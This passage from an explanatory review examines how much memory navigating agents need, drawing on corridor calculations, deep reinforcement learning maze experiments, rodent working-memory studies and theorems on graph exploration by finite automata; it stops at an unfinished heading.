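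Both types still emerged without the movement signals, because neighbouring places produced similar observations and the network could infer its movement from how they changed. The simulated animal therefore had continuous landmark information, which a blindfolded person lacks.

Wang and colleagues also connected two rooms by a corridor. Early in training, the grid-like units had a separate lattice in each room. Later, some units formed a single lattice across both rooms and the corridor, as grid cells in rats can. In other units, the orientation of the lattice gradually shifted from place to place, which they attribute to errors accumulated along the indirect route between the rooms.

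## Fixed goals and changing goals: what must be remembered in each

Even an agent that tracks its position perfectly has to know where the goal is. How much it must remember depends on whether the goal moves between episodes, and we can work out the amount using a simple corridor.

### A corridor of 21 cells

The cells are numbered 0 to 20 from west to east. The goal is at one end, and the agent starts in the middle, in cell 10. The 19 inner cells look alike, but the agent can tell when it has reached an end.

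If the goal is at the east end in every episode and the actions are compass moves, the agent can always go east and arrive in 10 steps without any memory. It doesn't need to know which cell it is in, because east is the right direction from all of them.

Now let the goal be at either end with equal probability in each episode. An agent that always goes east fails in half the episodes, because it reaches the wrong end, steps back and goes east again forever. A memoryless agent therefore has to choose at random in the inner cells. Suppose it tosses a fair coin there and always turns back at an end without a goal. With the goal in cell 20, let N_k be the average number of steps from cell k:

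N_k = 1 + ½N_(k−1) + ½N_(k+1),  with N₂₀ = 0 and N₀ = 1 + N₁

The solution is N_k = 400 − k², so the trip from cell 10 takes 300 steps on average. By symmetry, it takes just as long when the goal is in the west. Favouring one direction is worse overall. An agent that goes east 60 per cent of the time needs about 50 steps when the goal is in the east, but about 39,000 when it is in the west.

One bit of internal state removes most of these extra steps. If the agent remembers which way it is going, it can walk to one end and, if the goal isn't there, walk to the other. That takes 10 steps or 30, so the average is 20.

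The agent can also store this bit outside its network. Suppose its actions are "forward" and "turn around" instead of east and west, and its rule is to go forward unless it faces an end wall. This memoryless rule uses only the current view, yet the agent takes 10 steps or 31 (one of them to turn around), because the direction its body faces stores the bit. The result of comparing agents with and without recurrent connections can therefore depend on which actions they have.

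Next, suppose that each time the agent reaches the goal, it goes back to the middle of the corridor and has to find the goal again, as in the mazes of Mirowski and colleagues. The goal stays at the same end for the whole episode. If the agent forgets which end that was, it still averages 20 steps per trip. With one more bit to record the end, it needs only 10 steps on every later trip. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the random walker reaches the goal about three times, the agent that remembers only its direction about 50 times, and the agent that also remembers the goal's location about 99 times.

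An agent that makes compass moves can use one bit to remember both its direction of travel and the goal's location, provided the bit is kept through the restart. This works because the direction it was moving when it reached the goal is also the direction to the goal from the middle. An agent that moves "forward" cannot do this if it restarts facing a random way, because its orientation no longer stores anything useful. Remembering "the east end" doesn't help until it can tell which way is east.

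### What the weights can hold

The same reasoning applies to mazes and buildings. The table lists what an agent needs in order to return to a hidden goal by a short route.

| Task | What the weights can hold | Position in internal state? | Heading in internal state? | Goal location in internal state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, fixed layout | The layout, the goal and the right move from each recognizable place | Only where views leave it open | Only where views leave it open | No |
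| Changing goal, fixed layout | The layout, what each place looks like and a good search route | Only where views leave it open | Only where views leave it open | Yes, once the agent has found the goal |
| Changing goal, changing layout | General habits, such as how to search a building | Yes, relative to places seen in this episode | Yes, unless the agent has a compass | Yes, relative to those places |

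An agent may still need memory when the goal is fixed, as in the allocentric task of Pedamonti and colleagues. The same is true in the corridor for an agent without a compass. If the goal is always in the east but the agent starts facing a random direction, it has to search just as if the goal had moved.

An agent's weights can store a lot, and one blind simulated agent memorized the whole house in which it trained, but weights normally change slowly. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that travels from its home to a piece of food every day. One version learned only by adjusting its weights. On a 15×15 grid without barriers, where the shortest route is 14 steps, it averaged 80 steps a day over the first 20 days and still needed about 30 after 50 days, even though the researchers gave it its exact location. Another version recorded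 what it had seen and used the record to plan routes. It took 14 steps on every trip between days 21 and 30.

The weight-learning agent had to reach the food many times before the information spread to cells further away, and its learning became unstable when Madani and colleagues put barriers in a tenth of the cells. An agent that stores the food's location needs to find it only once.

### Why a random restart is hard

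Moving an agent to a random place breaks its path integration, because the agent has no movement of its own to add up. A desert ant has the same problem when an experimenter carries it to its nest. The agent's old position estimate becomes useless, as do a remembered list of turns and any egocentric memory, such as "the goal is ten metres behind me". An allocentric memory of the goal stays correct, but the agent can't use it until it knows its new pose.

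The agent has to recognize where it is from what it sees. In a fixed layout, its weights can hold what each place looks like. In a new building, it can recognize only places it has seen and stored during the episode.

*VTM-Nav* (2026), a system for finding objects in houses, has this problem between episodes. It keeps a memory of each house from one episode to the next, while the starting point and the target change. The agent can use that memory in a later search only after it has worked out its current position relative to what it stored. Each memory holds only what the agent gathered while navigating that house, with no object locations supplied by the designers. This memory does not fit the table's division, because it is neither stored in the weights nor lost at the end of an episode.

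### Trained agents in mazes

Mirowski and colleagues tested fixed and changing goals in mazes of the same sizes, so their results allow a fairly direct comparison. The small mazes had 5×10 cells and the large ones 9×15. The agents received a colour image at each step. Three of their designs matter most here:

- a feedforward network;
- a recurrent network with one recurrent layer;
- an enhanced recurrent network with two recurrent layers, which also received its own speed, last action and last reward, and had to predict the distances of things in the image as an extra training task.

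In the small maze with a fixed goal, the feedforward agent reached 83 per cent of a professional game player's score. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that its weights stored a good reaction to each view, or that it followed the walls. The recurrent agent reached 103 per cent and the enhanced one 125 per cent. In the large fixed-goal maze, the feedforward agent fell to 47 per cent, while the recurrent one reached 91 per cent. A memoryless agent therefore does not always do well even when the goal never moves, possibly because a larger maze has more places that look alike.

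The researchers also built an I-maze, a corridor with two arms at each end. The goal was in an alcove in one of the four arms, out of sight from the corridor, and it changed arms between episodes. Each time the agent found the goal, it went back to the central corridor. The task is similar to the 21-cell corridor, but with four possible ends instead of two.

The table gives the average number of seconds the best agent of each type took to first find the goal in an episode, followed by its average on later trips.

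| Maze | Feedforward | Recurrent | Enhanced recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 8.8, then 8.7 | 6.1, then 5.9 | 5.9, then 5.4 |
| Large, fixed goal | 24.2, then 22.9 | 15.5, then 14.9 | 10.9, then 11.0 |
| I-maze, changing goal | 9.3, then 9.0 | 15.3, then 3.2 | 8.8, then 2.5 |
| Small, changing goal | 11.0, then 9.9 | 11.1, then 9.2 | 14.0, then 7.1 |
| Large, changing goal | 27.3, then 28.2 | 21.5, then 29.7 | 15.4, then 15.0 |

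With a fixed goal, the first trip takes about as long as the others in every case, because the agent already knows from training where the goal is. In the I-maze, by contrast, the feedforward agent searched afresh on every trip, while the recurrent agent cut its time by nearly 80 per cent once it had found the goal. The recurrent agent's first search took longer than the feedforward agent's, but it earned about two and a half times as many points overall.

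In the small maze with a changing goal, the plain recurrent agent improved little more than the feedforward agent did, and it reached 61 per cent of the human score compared with the feedforward agent's 57.5 per cent. The enhanced agent halved its time to the goal after first finding it and reached 91 per cent of the human score. An agent may need memory and still fail to learn to use it, so a weak result from a recurrent network doesn't show that memory is useless for the task.

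In the large maze with a changing goal, no agent returned to the goal faster than it had first found it, which Mirowski and colleagues attribute to the maze's size and difficulty. The enhanced agent still scored highest of the three, at 59 per cent of the human score, so its advantage came from searching well on every trip rather than from remembering where the goal was.

### Knowing the place without knowing the goal

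The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier to identify the agent's current cell from the network's activity, without letting the classifier influence the agent. In the small maze with a changing goal, the classifier was right 85.5 per cent of the time for the enhanced agent and about 51 per cent for the other two. Random guessing among the 50 cells would be right 2 per cent of the time, so even the feedforward agent's response to a single image contained a lot of information about position.

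For the enhanced agent, the classifier's uncertainty jumped each time the simulator moved the agent to a new starting point. It then shrank as the agent looked around, much as the uncertainty in a belief state would.

Higher decoding accuracy tended to go with higher scores, but not always. In the large maze with a changing goal, the classifier located one version of the enhanced agent 81.5 per cent of the time, yet that agent took about as long to find the goal on later trips (16.0 seconds) as on the first (15.9 seconds). It had good information about its own position but apparently used none about the goal's. In the I-maze, position was easier to decode from the plain recurrent agent (87.8 per cent) than from a version of the enhanced agent (68.5 per cent) that scored higher.

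The I-maze is nearly symmetrical, and the same series of moves leads to diagonally opposite arms. Activity in the enhanced agent's second recurrent layer formed two main clusters, one for each pair of opposite arms, whereas the plain recurrent agent's activity formed four. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the enhanced agent's other recurrent layer supplied the information about the current goal. This fits the memory theorem, which requires an agent to distinguish only between histories that call for different choices.

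### New mazes, and what has changed since 2018

The mazes in that work changed their goals but not their walls. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, asked whether a similar agent could learn a layout it had never seen. They simplified the enhanced network, leaving out the speed input, and trained it at five stages of difficulty:

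1. The start, the goal and the maze are all fixed.
2. The start is random, and the goal and maze are fixed.
3. The goal is random, and the start and maze are fixed.
4. The start and goal are random, and the maze is fixed.
5. The start, goal and maze are all random.

At each stage, the agent had 1,200 steps to reach the goal as many times as it could. The researchers compared the time the agent took to first find the goal with its average time for later finds. They also divided the distance the agent covered after its first find by the length of the shortest route. They used ten mazes for the stages with a fixed maze, and trained on 1,000 mazes for the last stage.

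When the goal was fixed, the agent took nearly the shortest path, even from random starting points. When the goal changed but the maze did not, it reached the goal faster after first finding it, but took detours. When the maze changed too, it was no faster on later trips than on its first, in both its training mazes and 100 new ones. Training on 100 mazes instead of 10 raised its score, but training on 1,000 raised it no further. Dhiman and colleagues suspect that it had learned only a general way of exploring.

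One test of whether an agent remembered the goal used a square loop, the simplest maze with two routes to the goal. An agent that remembered the goal should have taken the shorter route, but the tested agent did so 50.4 per cent of the time, because it set off in whichever direction it was facing.

Their experiment is good evidence about one training method from that period, but it can't establish a limit on recurrent networks. The missing speed input may have made it harder for the network to track its own movements. The episodes were also a ninth as long as the longest in Mirowski and colleagues' work, so the agent had fewer chances to benefit from remembering the goal.

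Later agents do learn new layouts within an episode. In *ReLIC*, Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) trained agents that could draw on 64,000 steps of their own experience without changing their weights. The agents got better at finding objects in houses they had never seen as that experience grew. Their network used attention, which can look up individual past moments, instead of compressing everything into one fixed-size state.

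A fixed-size state can do this too. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), agents with several kinds of memory attempted the Key-to-Door task nine times in the same layout. Their success rate at the door rose from about 15 per cent on the first attempt to more than 80 per cent on the ninth. A version that could consult only a short buffer of recent steps stayed near 15 per cent. In a T-shaped maze with a cue, that version turned the same way on every trial and succeeded only when the cue pointed that way.

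*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes recurrent agents that foraged among scattered food patches. They first explored, then took direct routes back to patches they remembered, without being given a list of patches or a separate system for storing maps. They also sometimes returned to their starting point, possibly to reorient themselves. Poor estimates of their position appeared to limit their performance over long distances. So the problem that Dhiman and colleagues found no longer affects all agents, but memory for goals still depends on good self-localization in large environments.

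### Goals an agent can see

A changing goal calls for memory only if the agent loses sight of it. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, trained memoryless agents on two tasks in a square room 2.75 m across. In one, the goal was a fixed, unmarked spot that the agent could locate from the colours of the walls. In the other, it was a red cylinder that moved every ten trials. The agents had a 240-degree field of view, so a single view usually contained a lot of information, and a feedforward network learned both tasks.

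The researchers gave the agents two sets of actions. Compass actions moved the agent one step in any of six fixed directions or turned it to face one of them. Body-centred actions moved it forward or turned it 60 degrees to the left or right. When both sets were available, the agents came to prefer compass actions for the fixed spot and body-centred actions for the cylinder. This makes sense because the compass direction from a given place to a fixed spot never changes, while a cylinder on the agent's left requires a left turn wherever the agent is.

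Vijayabaskaran and Cheng then looked at the 50 units in the network's last layer before its output. In agents that used compass actions to reach the fixed spot, place-like units emerged, each active in one part of the room whichever way the agent faced. In agents that used body-centred actions to reach the cylinder, many units responded when the cylinder was at a certain distance and angle from the agent's body.

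The available actions mattered as much as the task. Agents limited to body-centred actions also learned to reach the fixed spot, but they developed no place-like units. Agents limited to compass actions learned to reach the cylinder more slowly than agents with body-centred actions and had far fewer body-centred units.

Agents could solve the training task with either set of actions, but they generalized better with the matching set. The researchers withheld a fifth of the starting points from training and tested the agents on those. In the fixed-goal task, agents with body-centred actions did worse than agents with compass actions, and the gap grew in larger rooms. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suggest that the agents with body-centred actions had learned responses to particular views instead of a general rule. In the moving-cylinder task, agents with compass actions did worse than agents with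 body-centred actions at new cylinder positions, especially when the researchers removed the walls and lights that showed where in the room the agent was.

The researchers added noise to different types of units to find out which ones the agents relied on. In the fixed-goal task with compass actions, disturbing place-like units hurt performance the most. In the cylinder task, disturbing any type of unit ruined performance.

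These networks developed place-like units without any internal state, so such units alone are not evidence that an agent remembers or tracks anything. A unit can respond to a place because the view there is recognizable. Stronger evidence would be a unit that keeps its response when the view is no longer enough to determine the agent's position, as in the experiments on path integration.

### Fixed platforms and ambiguous walls

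The fixed-spot task resembles the Morris water maze, a standard test for rats and mice. The animal swims in a pool of opaque water and can use only its surroundings to find a platform hidden under the surface. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023) describes recurrent agents that had to find a hidden platform near one corner of a square arena. The platform was always in the same place, but the agent started at a random position and heading, and its field of view was only about 57 degrees wide.

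Liu and Borisyuk varied the visual cues on the walls. With four differently coloured walls, the agents learned to go almost straight to the platform. With only a small poster on the north wall, the task was much harder. The agent had to find the poster, work out its own position and then swim to the platform, ideally without turning back to check, because turning took time. The agents ended up using a mixture of direct routes and what the researchers called corner testing, trying the nearest corner first and correcting afterwards.

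In two versions, symmetry prevented the agents from working out their position. When opposite walls had the same colour, two corners looked identical. The agents tried the corner nearest their line of sight and went to the other if that failed, so they were right the first time in half the episodes. When all four walls were the same colour, they had to go from corner to corner until they reached the right one.

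In the corridor task, the platform never moved, but the agents couldn't tell which corner was which, so they had to search in every episode. Finding that a corner didn't have the platform helped only an agent that could remember trying it or could keep circling in one direction. Liu and Borisyuk didn't train feedforward agents for comparison, so the results don't show how much the search depended on the network's memory.

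A later study, Liu and Borisyuk's *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), kept the goal fixed but varied part of the layout. A shortcut through a wall was open in some episodes and closed in others, and a purple section of wall marked it when it was closed. The weights could store the goal, both routes and the meaning of the purple wall, but the agent had to look to find out whether the shortcut was open in a given episode. When it was open in 10 per cent of training episodes, the agents ended up using it about half the time it was available. When it was open in at least 30 per cent, they nearly always used it.

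All the agents quickly learned the long route. Units that responded consistently to position appeared during the same early stage of training, while sensitivity to the purple wall developed later. An agent can therefore represent its position accurately enough to reach a fixed goal long before it responds to the changes that matter.

### Reference memory and working memory in rats

Psychologists drew a similar distinction for animals decades ago. Reference memory holds what stays the same from trial to trial, and working memory holds what applies only to the current trial. David Olton developed the distinction with the radial maze, in which arms lead out from a central platform.

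In *Spatial working memory deficits in GluA1 AMPA receptor subunit knockout mice*, Sanderson, McHugh and colleagues (2010) describe a six-arm version that tested memory for both constant and changing facts. The same three arms contained food at the start of every trial. A mouse made a reference memory error if it entered an arm that never had food, and a working memory error if it returned to an arm it had already emptied on that trial.

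The water maze can also test memory for both fixed and changing goals, with the same pool and platform. If the platform stays in one place, a rat can learn its location over many days. *Characterizing cognitive aging of working memory and executive function in animal models* (Bizon, Foster and colleagues, 2012) reviews another version, in which the experimenters move the platform every day. The rat finds it by searching on the first trial and, after a delay, has a second trial with the platform in the same place. The memory score is how much shorter the rat's path is on the second trial, which is nearly the same measure as the before-and-after times of Mirowski and colleagues.

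Bizon's group used this test with 67 rats of three ages. After a delay of 30 minutes, all three age groups did equally well. After two hours, the old rats did worse than the younger ones, and after six hours the middle-aged rats also did worse than the young ones. The scores did not correlate with how well the same rats had learned a platform that stayed put, so a rat that was good at remembering a constant location could be bad at remembering the current day's, or the reverse.

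Damage to the hippocampus harms memory for both fixed and changing goals, but more selective interventions can impair one and spare the other. Mice that lack GluA1, a component of a receptor that passes signals between neurons, learn the location of a fixed platform as well as normal mice. They also learn which arms of the radial maze never have food, but they keep returning to arms they have just emptied. In a T-shaped maze where the food is always in the arm they did not enter last, they never do better than chance, even after long training.

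Serrano, Friedman and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *PKMζ Maintains Spatial, Instrumental, and Classically Conditioned Long-Term Memories* (2008). They trained rats in a radial maze with food in four of its eight arms, then injected a drug into the hippocampus. Two hours later, the rats chose no better than untrained rats because they entered arms that never had food, but they did not return to emptied arms any more often than before. The same drug made rats in the water maze search less precisely for a fixed platform, though they still spent most of their time in the correct quarter of the pool.

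Together, the two interventions are strong evidence that the brain doesn't handle constant and changing locations in exactly the same way. The comparison with weights and internal state is limited, though, because a trained network's weights usually stay fixed during an episode, while a rat's brain keeps learning throughout. A rat that remembers a platform's location for six hours probably stores it in changed connections between neurons rather than in continuous activity. Rats' working memory therefore has a similar function to internal state but may work quite differently.

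Sanderson and colleagues also warn that the two terms describe tasks well but explain little about the psychology behind them. They propose that mice without GluA1 lack a short-term sense of familiarity. Normal mice prefer places they haven't just visited, even without a reward, so they may alternate between arms without having learned a rule. On this account, the missing information is very simple, but it still has to last from one choice to the next.

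### When the last goal misleads

An outdated memory of a goal can be worse than no memory of it. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* discusses a water-maze experiment in which a landmark stayed at a fixed distance and direction from the platform, and both moved to a new place after every four trials. On the first trial after a move, rats with hippocampal damage found the platform faster than healthy rats, because the healthy rats lingered where it had been before.

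The damaged rats improved little over the four trials with the platform in one place, but they got better from one block of trials to the next. They seem to have learned the platform's fixed position relative to the landmark. An artificial agent could store that relation in its weights, but it would have to keep the platform's current place in the pool in its internal state.

Some goals move in a pattern, so an agent benefits from remembering several past locations. Madani and colleagues tested this with food that appeared in one of a few corners. When the food alternated daily between two corners, yesterday's location was always wrong. An agent that kept one day of memories needed 178 steps on average, while one that kept two days needed 28. When the food instead appeared in either corner at random, the agent needed 124 steps with one day of memories and 55 with ten. With a longer memory,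 the agent is less likely to lose its record of one corner after several days of food in the other. With four corners chosen at random, the agent still needed 129 steps with ten days of memories, because it knew the possible places but not which one to try first.

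## Searching within an episode: remembering where one has been

When an agent has to search for a goal that has moved to an unknown place, memory can keep the agent from searching the same places again. Once the agent has found the goal, memory can also help it return there. Avoiding places it has already searched usually takes much more information than returning to the goal.

### Counting the bits

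In a maze on a 10×10 grid where the agent can face four ways, there are 400 possible poses, so storing the agent's pose takes log₂ 400 = 8.6 bits. Storing the goal's location, which is one of 100 cells, takes 6.6 bits. A record of which cells the agent has visited can take up to 100 bits, one per cell.

| Grid | Pose | Goal location | Record of visited cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 8.6 bits | 6.6 bits | up to 100 bits |
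| 30×30 | 11.8 bits | 9.8 bits | up to 900 bits |
| 100×100 | 15.3 bits | 13.3 bits | up to 10,000 bits |

The memory needed to store the agent's pose and the goal location grows with the logarithm of the area, while the memory needed to record where the agent has been grows in proportion to the area it has explored.

If the layout is also new, an agent may need to remember more than the goal's location to return to it. A 10×10 grid has 180 places between neighbouring cells where a wall could be, so a complete record of the walls takes up to 180 bits.

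An agent that searches in a fixed order may need to store almost nothing about which cells it has visited. In an empty room, an agent that starts in a corner and sweeps row by row has covered every row behind it, so its position shows where it has been. In the 21-cell corridor, one bit of heading served the same purpose. Interior walls spoil this method because they force detours and leave pockets of unvisited cells behind the agent.

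### Depth-first search

An agent that keeps the full record can search any maze by depth-first search, which repeats three steps:

1. Mark the current cell as visited.
2. If a neighbouring cell is open and unmarked, move into it and remember the way back.
3. If there is no such cell, go back to the cell from which the agent first entered this one.

The search ends when the agent is at its starting cell and has no unmarked neighbours left. Suppose the starting cell A opens only onto B. From B, one passage leads to a dead end, C, and another leads through D to E. The agent covers these five cells in eight moves, going from A to B to C, back to B, through D to E, and then back through D and B to A.

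The agent enters each new cell once and backs out of it once. With 100 connected cells, there are 99 besides the start, so the search takes at most 198 moves, whatever the layout.

To do this, the agent has to know whether a neighbouring cell is marked before it steps in. If the marks are in its internal state, it needs to know its pose to look up the right one. A path integration error can therefore make it skip an unvisited cell that may contain the goal. The agent must also store the direction back from each cell on its current route, which takes two bits per cell and at most 198 bits in total.

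An agent with no memory can choose an open direction at random at every step. Suppose the 100 cells form one winding corridor with the agent at one end and the goal at the other. Depth-first search reaches the goal in 99 moves, while the random walk takes 99², or 9,801, on average. In any maze of 100 cells without loops, a random walk takes at most 19,602 moves (2 × 99 × 99) on average to visit every cell.

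A maze without loops does not require a record of visited cells, though. In *Label-Guided Graph Exploration by a Finite Automaton*, Cohen, Fraigniaud and colleagues describe a robot with no memory that always leaves a junction by the next exit after the one it came in by. The robot only has to sense which way it came in. It is in effect following a wall, and it visits every cell in the same 198 moves. The 100-bit record is useful when the maze has loops, because a wall follower can then circle one part forever.

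### Searching with very little memory

Computer scientists have studied how much memory a robot needs to search any maze, including mazes with loops. Their usual model treats the maze as a graph, a set of places joined by passages. The places are unlabeled, so the robot cannot recognize one it has seen before. It senses only how many exits a place has and which one it entered through.

A finite automaton is a robot with a fixed number of internal states, however large the maze. Hoffmann (1981), in *One pebble does not suffice to search plane labyrinths*, credits Lothar Budach with proving in 1975 that no finite automaton can search every flat maze. Budach published the full proof in 1978. The mazes are chessboards with some squares blocked, and as Ilcinkas (2004) points out in *Graph Exploration by Automata*, the robot always knows which way is north. Even so, every such robot has some maze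 it cannot search, although another robot may be able to search that maze.

A robot with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible internal states. A 10×10 maze has 100 cells, and the robot can face four ways in each, so there are at most 400 × 1,024 = 409,600 combinations of position, heading and internal state. If the robot follows a fixed rule and a combination comes up twice, everything after it will repeat too. A robot that has not found the goal after 409,600 moves will therefore never find it. Ilcinkas explains that a designer who knows the robot's rule can use this periodic behaviour to build a maze that leads the robot round in a cycle.

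The maze that a robot fails to explore does not have to be large. In *Graph Exploration by a Finite Automaton*, Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and colleagues (2005) proved that for any robot with K states, there is a graph of at most K + 1 places that it cannot fully explore. Their robots, unlike Budach's, have no compass. A robot with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 states, so there is a graph of at most 1,025 places that it cannot fully explore.

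### What a compass and two markers add

Blum and Kozen showed in 1978 that a finite automaton with a compass can search every flat maze if it also has two pebbles, markers it can drop and pick up again. Hoffmann proved that one pebble is not enough.

Without the compass, pebbles help much less. Cohen and colleagues recount that Blum and Kozen proved a robot with three pebbles cannot explore all graphs, Kozen extended the result to four, and Rollik proved in 1980 that no finite number of pebbles is enough. Rollik's result holds even for graphs that can be drawn flat without crossings and have three exits at every place.

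A robot with a compass can use a counter instead of the pebbles. LaValle, in *Algorithms for maze searching*, explains the method for a grid with obstacles. The robot follows walls and keeps track of two quantities:

- Its latitude, the number of squares it is north of its start.
- The number of right turns minus left turns it has made on its way round a loop. This is 4 for a clockwise loop and −4 for an anticlockwise one. The remainder after dividing by 3 is enough to tell them apart, because it is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

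These two facts let the robot identify one corner on every obstacle, the westernmost of its southernmost corners. The robot then behaves as if a thin wall ran south from that corner to the next obstacle or the outer wall. These imaginary walls connect all the obstacles to the outer wall, so the robot can follow all the edges in a single closed loop. It zigzags along the way to cover the open squares in between.

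On a 10×10 grid, the latitude lies between −9 and 9, which takes 4.2 bits to store, and the robot needs only a fixed number of other states. It is certain to find any object that it can recognize on arrival. But LaValle points out that the robot has no map at the end. If someone then carries the robot to another part of the maze, it has to search again, because its memory doesn't include where the object was.

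### Graphs without a compass

Fraigniaud and colleagues proved that, for general graphs, a robot needs memory proportional to D log d, where d is the largest number of exits at any place and D is the diameter, the number of steps on the shortest route between the two places furthest apart.

A version of depth-first search does this. The robot explores every route up to a small depth, then repeats the search with greater and greater depths. It stores only the exits that lead back to its start. With a diameter of 18 and four exits at every place, this takes about 18 × 2 = 36 bits. But the robot doesn't mark the places it visits, so it enters them again by every possible route. There can be 4 × 3¹⁷, or more than 500 million, routes of 18 steps that never turn straight back.

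Fraigniaud and colleagues also proved the matching lower bound, that no robot can explore all graphs of a given diameter D and number of exits d with substantially less memory. The largest of these graphs have roughly d^D places, a number whose logarithm is D log d. Much less memory can be enough for a building with only a hundred rooms. Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm, in *Undirected Graph Exploration with Θ(log log n) Pebbles*, state that memory proportional to log *n* is both necessary and sufficient for a robot to explore every graph of up to *n* places.

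The upper bound comes from *Undirected Connectivity in Log-Space* (Reingold, 2008). Aleliunas and others had shown in 1979 that a random walk visits every place in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n*, the size of the graph. A random walker needs memory only to count its steps, and only if it has to know when to stop. Reingold replaced the random choices with a fixed list of turns, each counted from the exit by which the robot has just entered. The same list takes the robot through every graph of a given size, and the robot can work it out as it goes, using memory proportional to log *n*.

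The list's length is polynomial in the number of places, n, but can still be large. Disser and colleagues cite a result that, in graphs where every place has Δ exits, a list of randomly chosen exits almost always works if its length is on the order of Δ²n³ log n. For 100 places with four exits each, that is roughly 100 million steps, ignoring a constant factor.

| Method | Memory | Moves for 100 places |
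|---|---|---|
| Random choice at every step | None | Up to 19,602 on average, if there are no loops |
| Reingold's list of turns | Proportional to log *n* | Polynomial in *n*, but possibly very many |
| Depth-first search without marks | Proportional to D log d | Can grow exponentially with the diameter |
| Depth-first search with marks | Up to about 300 bits | At most 198 |

Memory shortens a search most when it stores information that identifies places the agent has already visited. More memory does not shorten every search. For example, depth-first search without marks can use more memory than Reingold's method and take longer.

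### Leaving the memory in the maze

A robot can keep this information outside itself. Disser and colleagues treat pebbles as memory that the robot spreads over the graph. They show that, in any graph of *n* places with a limited number of exits per place, about log log *n* distinguishable pebbles reduce the robot's own memory from the order of log *n* bits to the order of log log *n* bits.

Cohen and colleagues let a designer pick one place as the root and colour every other place white, black or red according to its distance from the root, repeating the three colours in order. If the robot is at a white place, a black neighbour is one step further from the root and a red one is one step nearer. With these colours, a robot with fewer than 25 states can explore any graph in at most 20 moves per passage. In an open 10×10 grid with 180 passages, that is at most 3,600 moves. The colours take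 up to two bits per place, or up to 200 bits for the grid, so most of the memory is now stored in the grid.

Marks also solve a problem that extra internal state alone does not. In a ring of identical places, a robot cannot tell whether it has completed a lap or is still on its first lap of a larger ring. Cohen and colleagues note that a robot which cannot mark places can never be sure, in an arbitrary graph, that it has finished exploring. Such a robot, searching for a goal that may not exist, would never know when to give up. *Space Lower Bounds for Graph Exploration* shows that a single pebble solves this problem for a robot with memory proportional to D log d.

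These theorems cover the worst case, in which the maze may have been built to trap the robot and all places look alike. Real buildings have signs, windows and furniture that can help tell places apart. The theorems show which searches are possible with a given amount of memory, but not how a trained agent will search.

### Early agents that learned to search and return

*Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (Heess, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) describes an early test of both uses of memory, with agents trained on a simplified water maze. The agent moved around a circular pool by controlling its acceleration. The pool contained a platform that the agent could sense only while on it. After the agent had spent five steps on the platform, the simulator moved it to a random place, while the platform stayed where it was for the rest of the 200-step episode. The platform's location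 changed between episodes.

The recurrent agents reached the platform much faster on their second and third attempts than on their first. An agent without recurrence learned a limited search strategy, but it did not return to the platform any faster after finding it.

Two kinds of recurrent agent did about equally well, one that chose its actions at random from a learned distribution and one that did not. An agent with internal state can search systematically, without the random choice that researchers had sometimes presumed a search strategy requires. A memoryless agent does need random choice in the corridor of three identical cells.

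Heess and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to fetch an object and bring it back to where its hand had started. The arm without memory still picked up the object but then carried it to a default position, as one would expect if the weights stored a typical destination and nothing stored the actual one.

The agents in the pool lost their knowledge at the end of each episode. *Been There, Done That* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced an agent that could recall earlier episodes. Its maze was a 4×4 grid with a hidden goal, and each episode lasted 20 steps. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it restarted at a random cell. Each episode came with a barcode. Within a set of 100 episodes, ten barcodes appeared ten times each, and the same barcode always meant the same goal. The pairings were reshuffled between sets, so the weights could not store them.

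At the end of each episode, the system saved the activity of the agent's recurrent memory cells under the current barcode. When a similar barcode appeared, it retrieved the saved activity and added it to the current activity, with a learned gate controlling how much was added. The agent therefore continued in nearly the same internal state as when it had last known the goal.

With its weights frozen, the agent explored the first time it encountered a barcode. The second time, it took a shortest path to the goal in the sample runs that Ritter and colleagues show. It also earned more reward than any agent could without memory of earlier episodes.

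Identifying one of sixteen cells takes four bits, so ten goal locations need only 40 bits, far less than the system stored. The form of the memory mattered more than its size. Supplying the retrieved activity as an ordinary extra input reduced performance to chance, probably because so many numbers obscured the useful signals.

The task made the other parts of navigation easy. The agent received its coordinates, so it did not need path integration, and a barcode identified each maze at once. Ritter and colleagues point out that an agent in a more realistic maze might have to look at several corridors before it could identify the maze.

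### Foraging in ForageWorld

The recurrent foragers in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) faced a much larger search. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96×96 grid with a new layout in every episode. The agent starts at the centre and sees the 9×11 cells around it, about 1 per cent of the arena. Storing its position takes 13.2 bits, and recording every visited cell would take up to 9,216 bits. But since the agent sees 99 cells at once, it could record only which blocks of that size it had seen, which takes about 93 bits. Storing the locations of ten food patches would take another 132 bits.

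The agent has to stay alive. It eats cows, which appear at fixed points, wander away, and run out locally as the agent eats them. Lakes never run dry, and predators chase the agent when they see it. The agent earns 0.5 points per step while its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that falls below. An episode can last 100,000 steps, but even good agents usually die earlier.

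The network had 512 recurrent units and trained for three billion steps. In most of the analyses, it was also trained to output its position relative to its starting point.

Early in training, the agents stayed near the start for long periods. After about 20,000 rounds, a little under halfway through training, they abruptly began to travel much further. Trained agents explored a new arena in loops that widened and rotated around the starting point, much like the search paths of ants and bees. Like a row-by-row sweep, this regular pattern may reduce the agent's need for a detailed record of where it has been, because its distance from the start roughly indicates which areas it has covered. Most successful agents had covered most of the arena by the end of the episode.

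The agents kept exploring while they revisited patches they knew. They ate about once every 95 steps, drank about once every 30 and slept for about a quarter of the time.

#### Which patch to revisit

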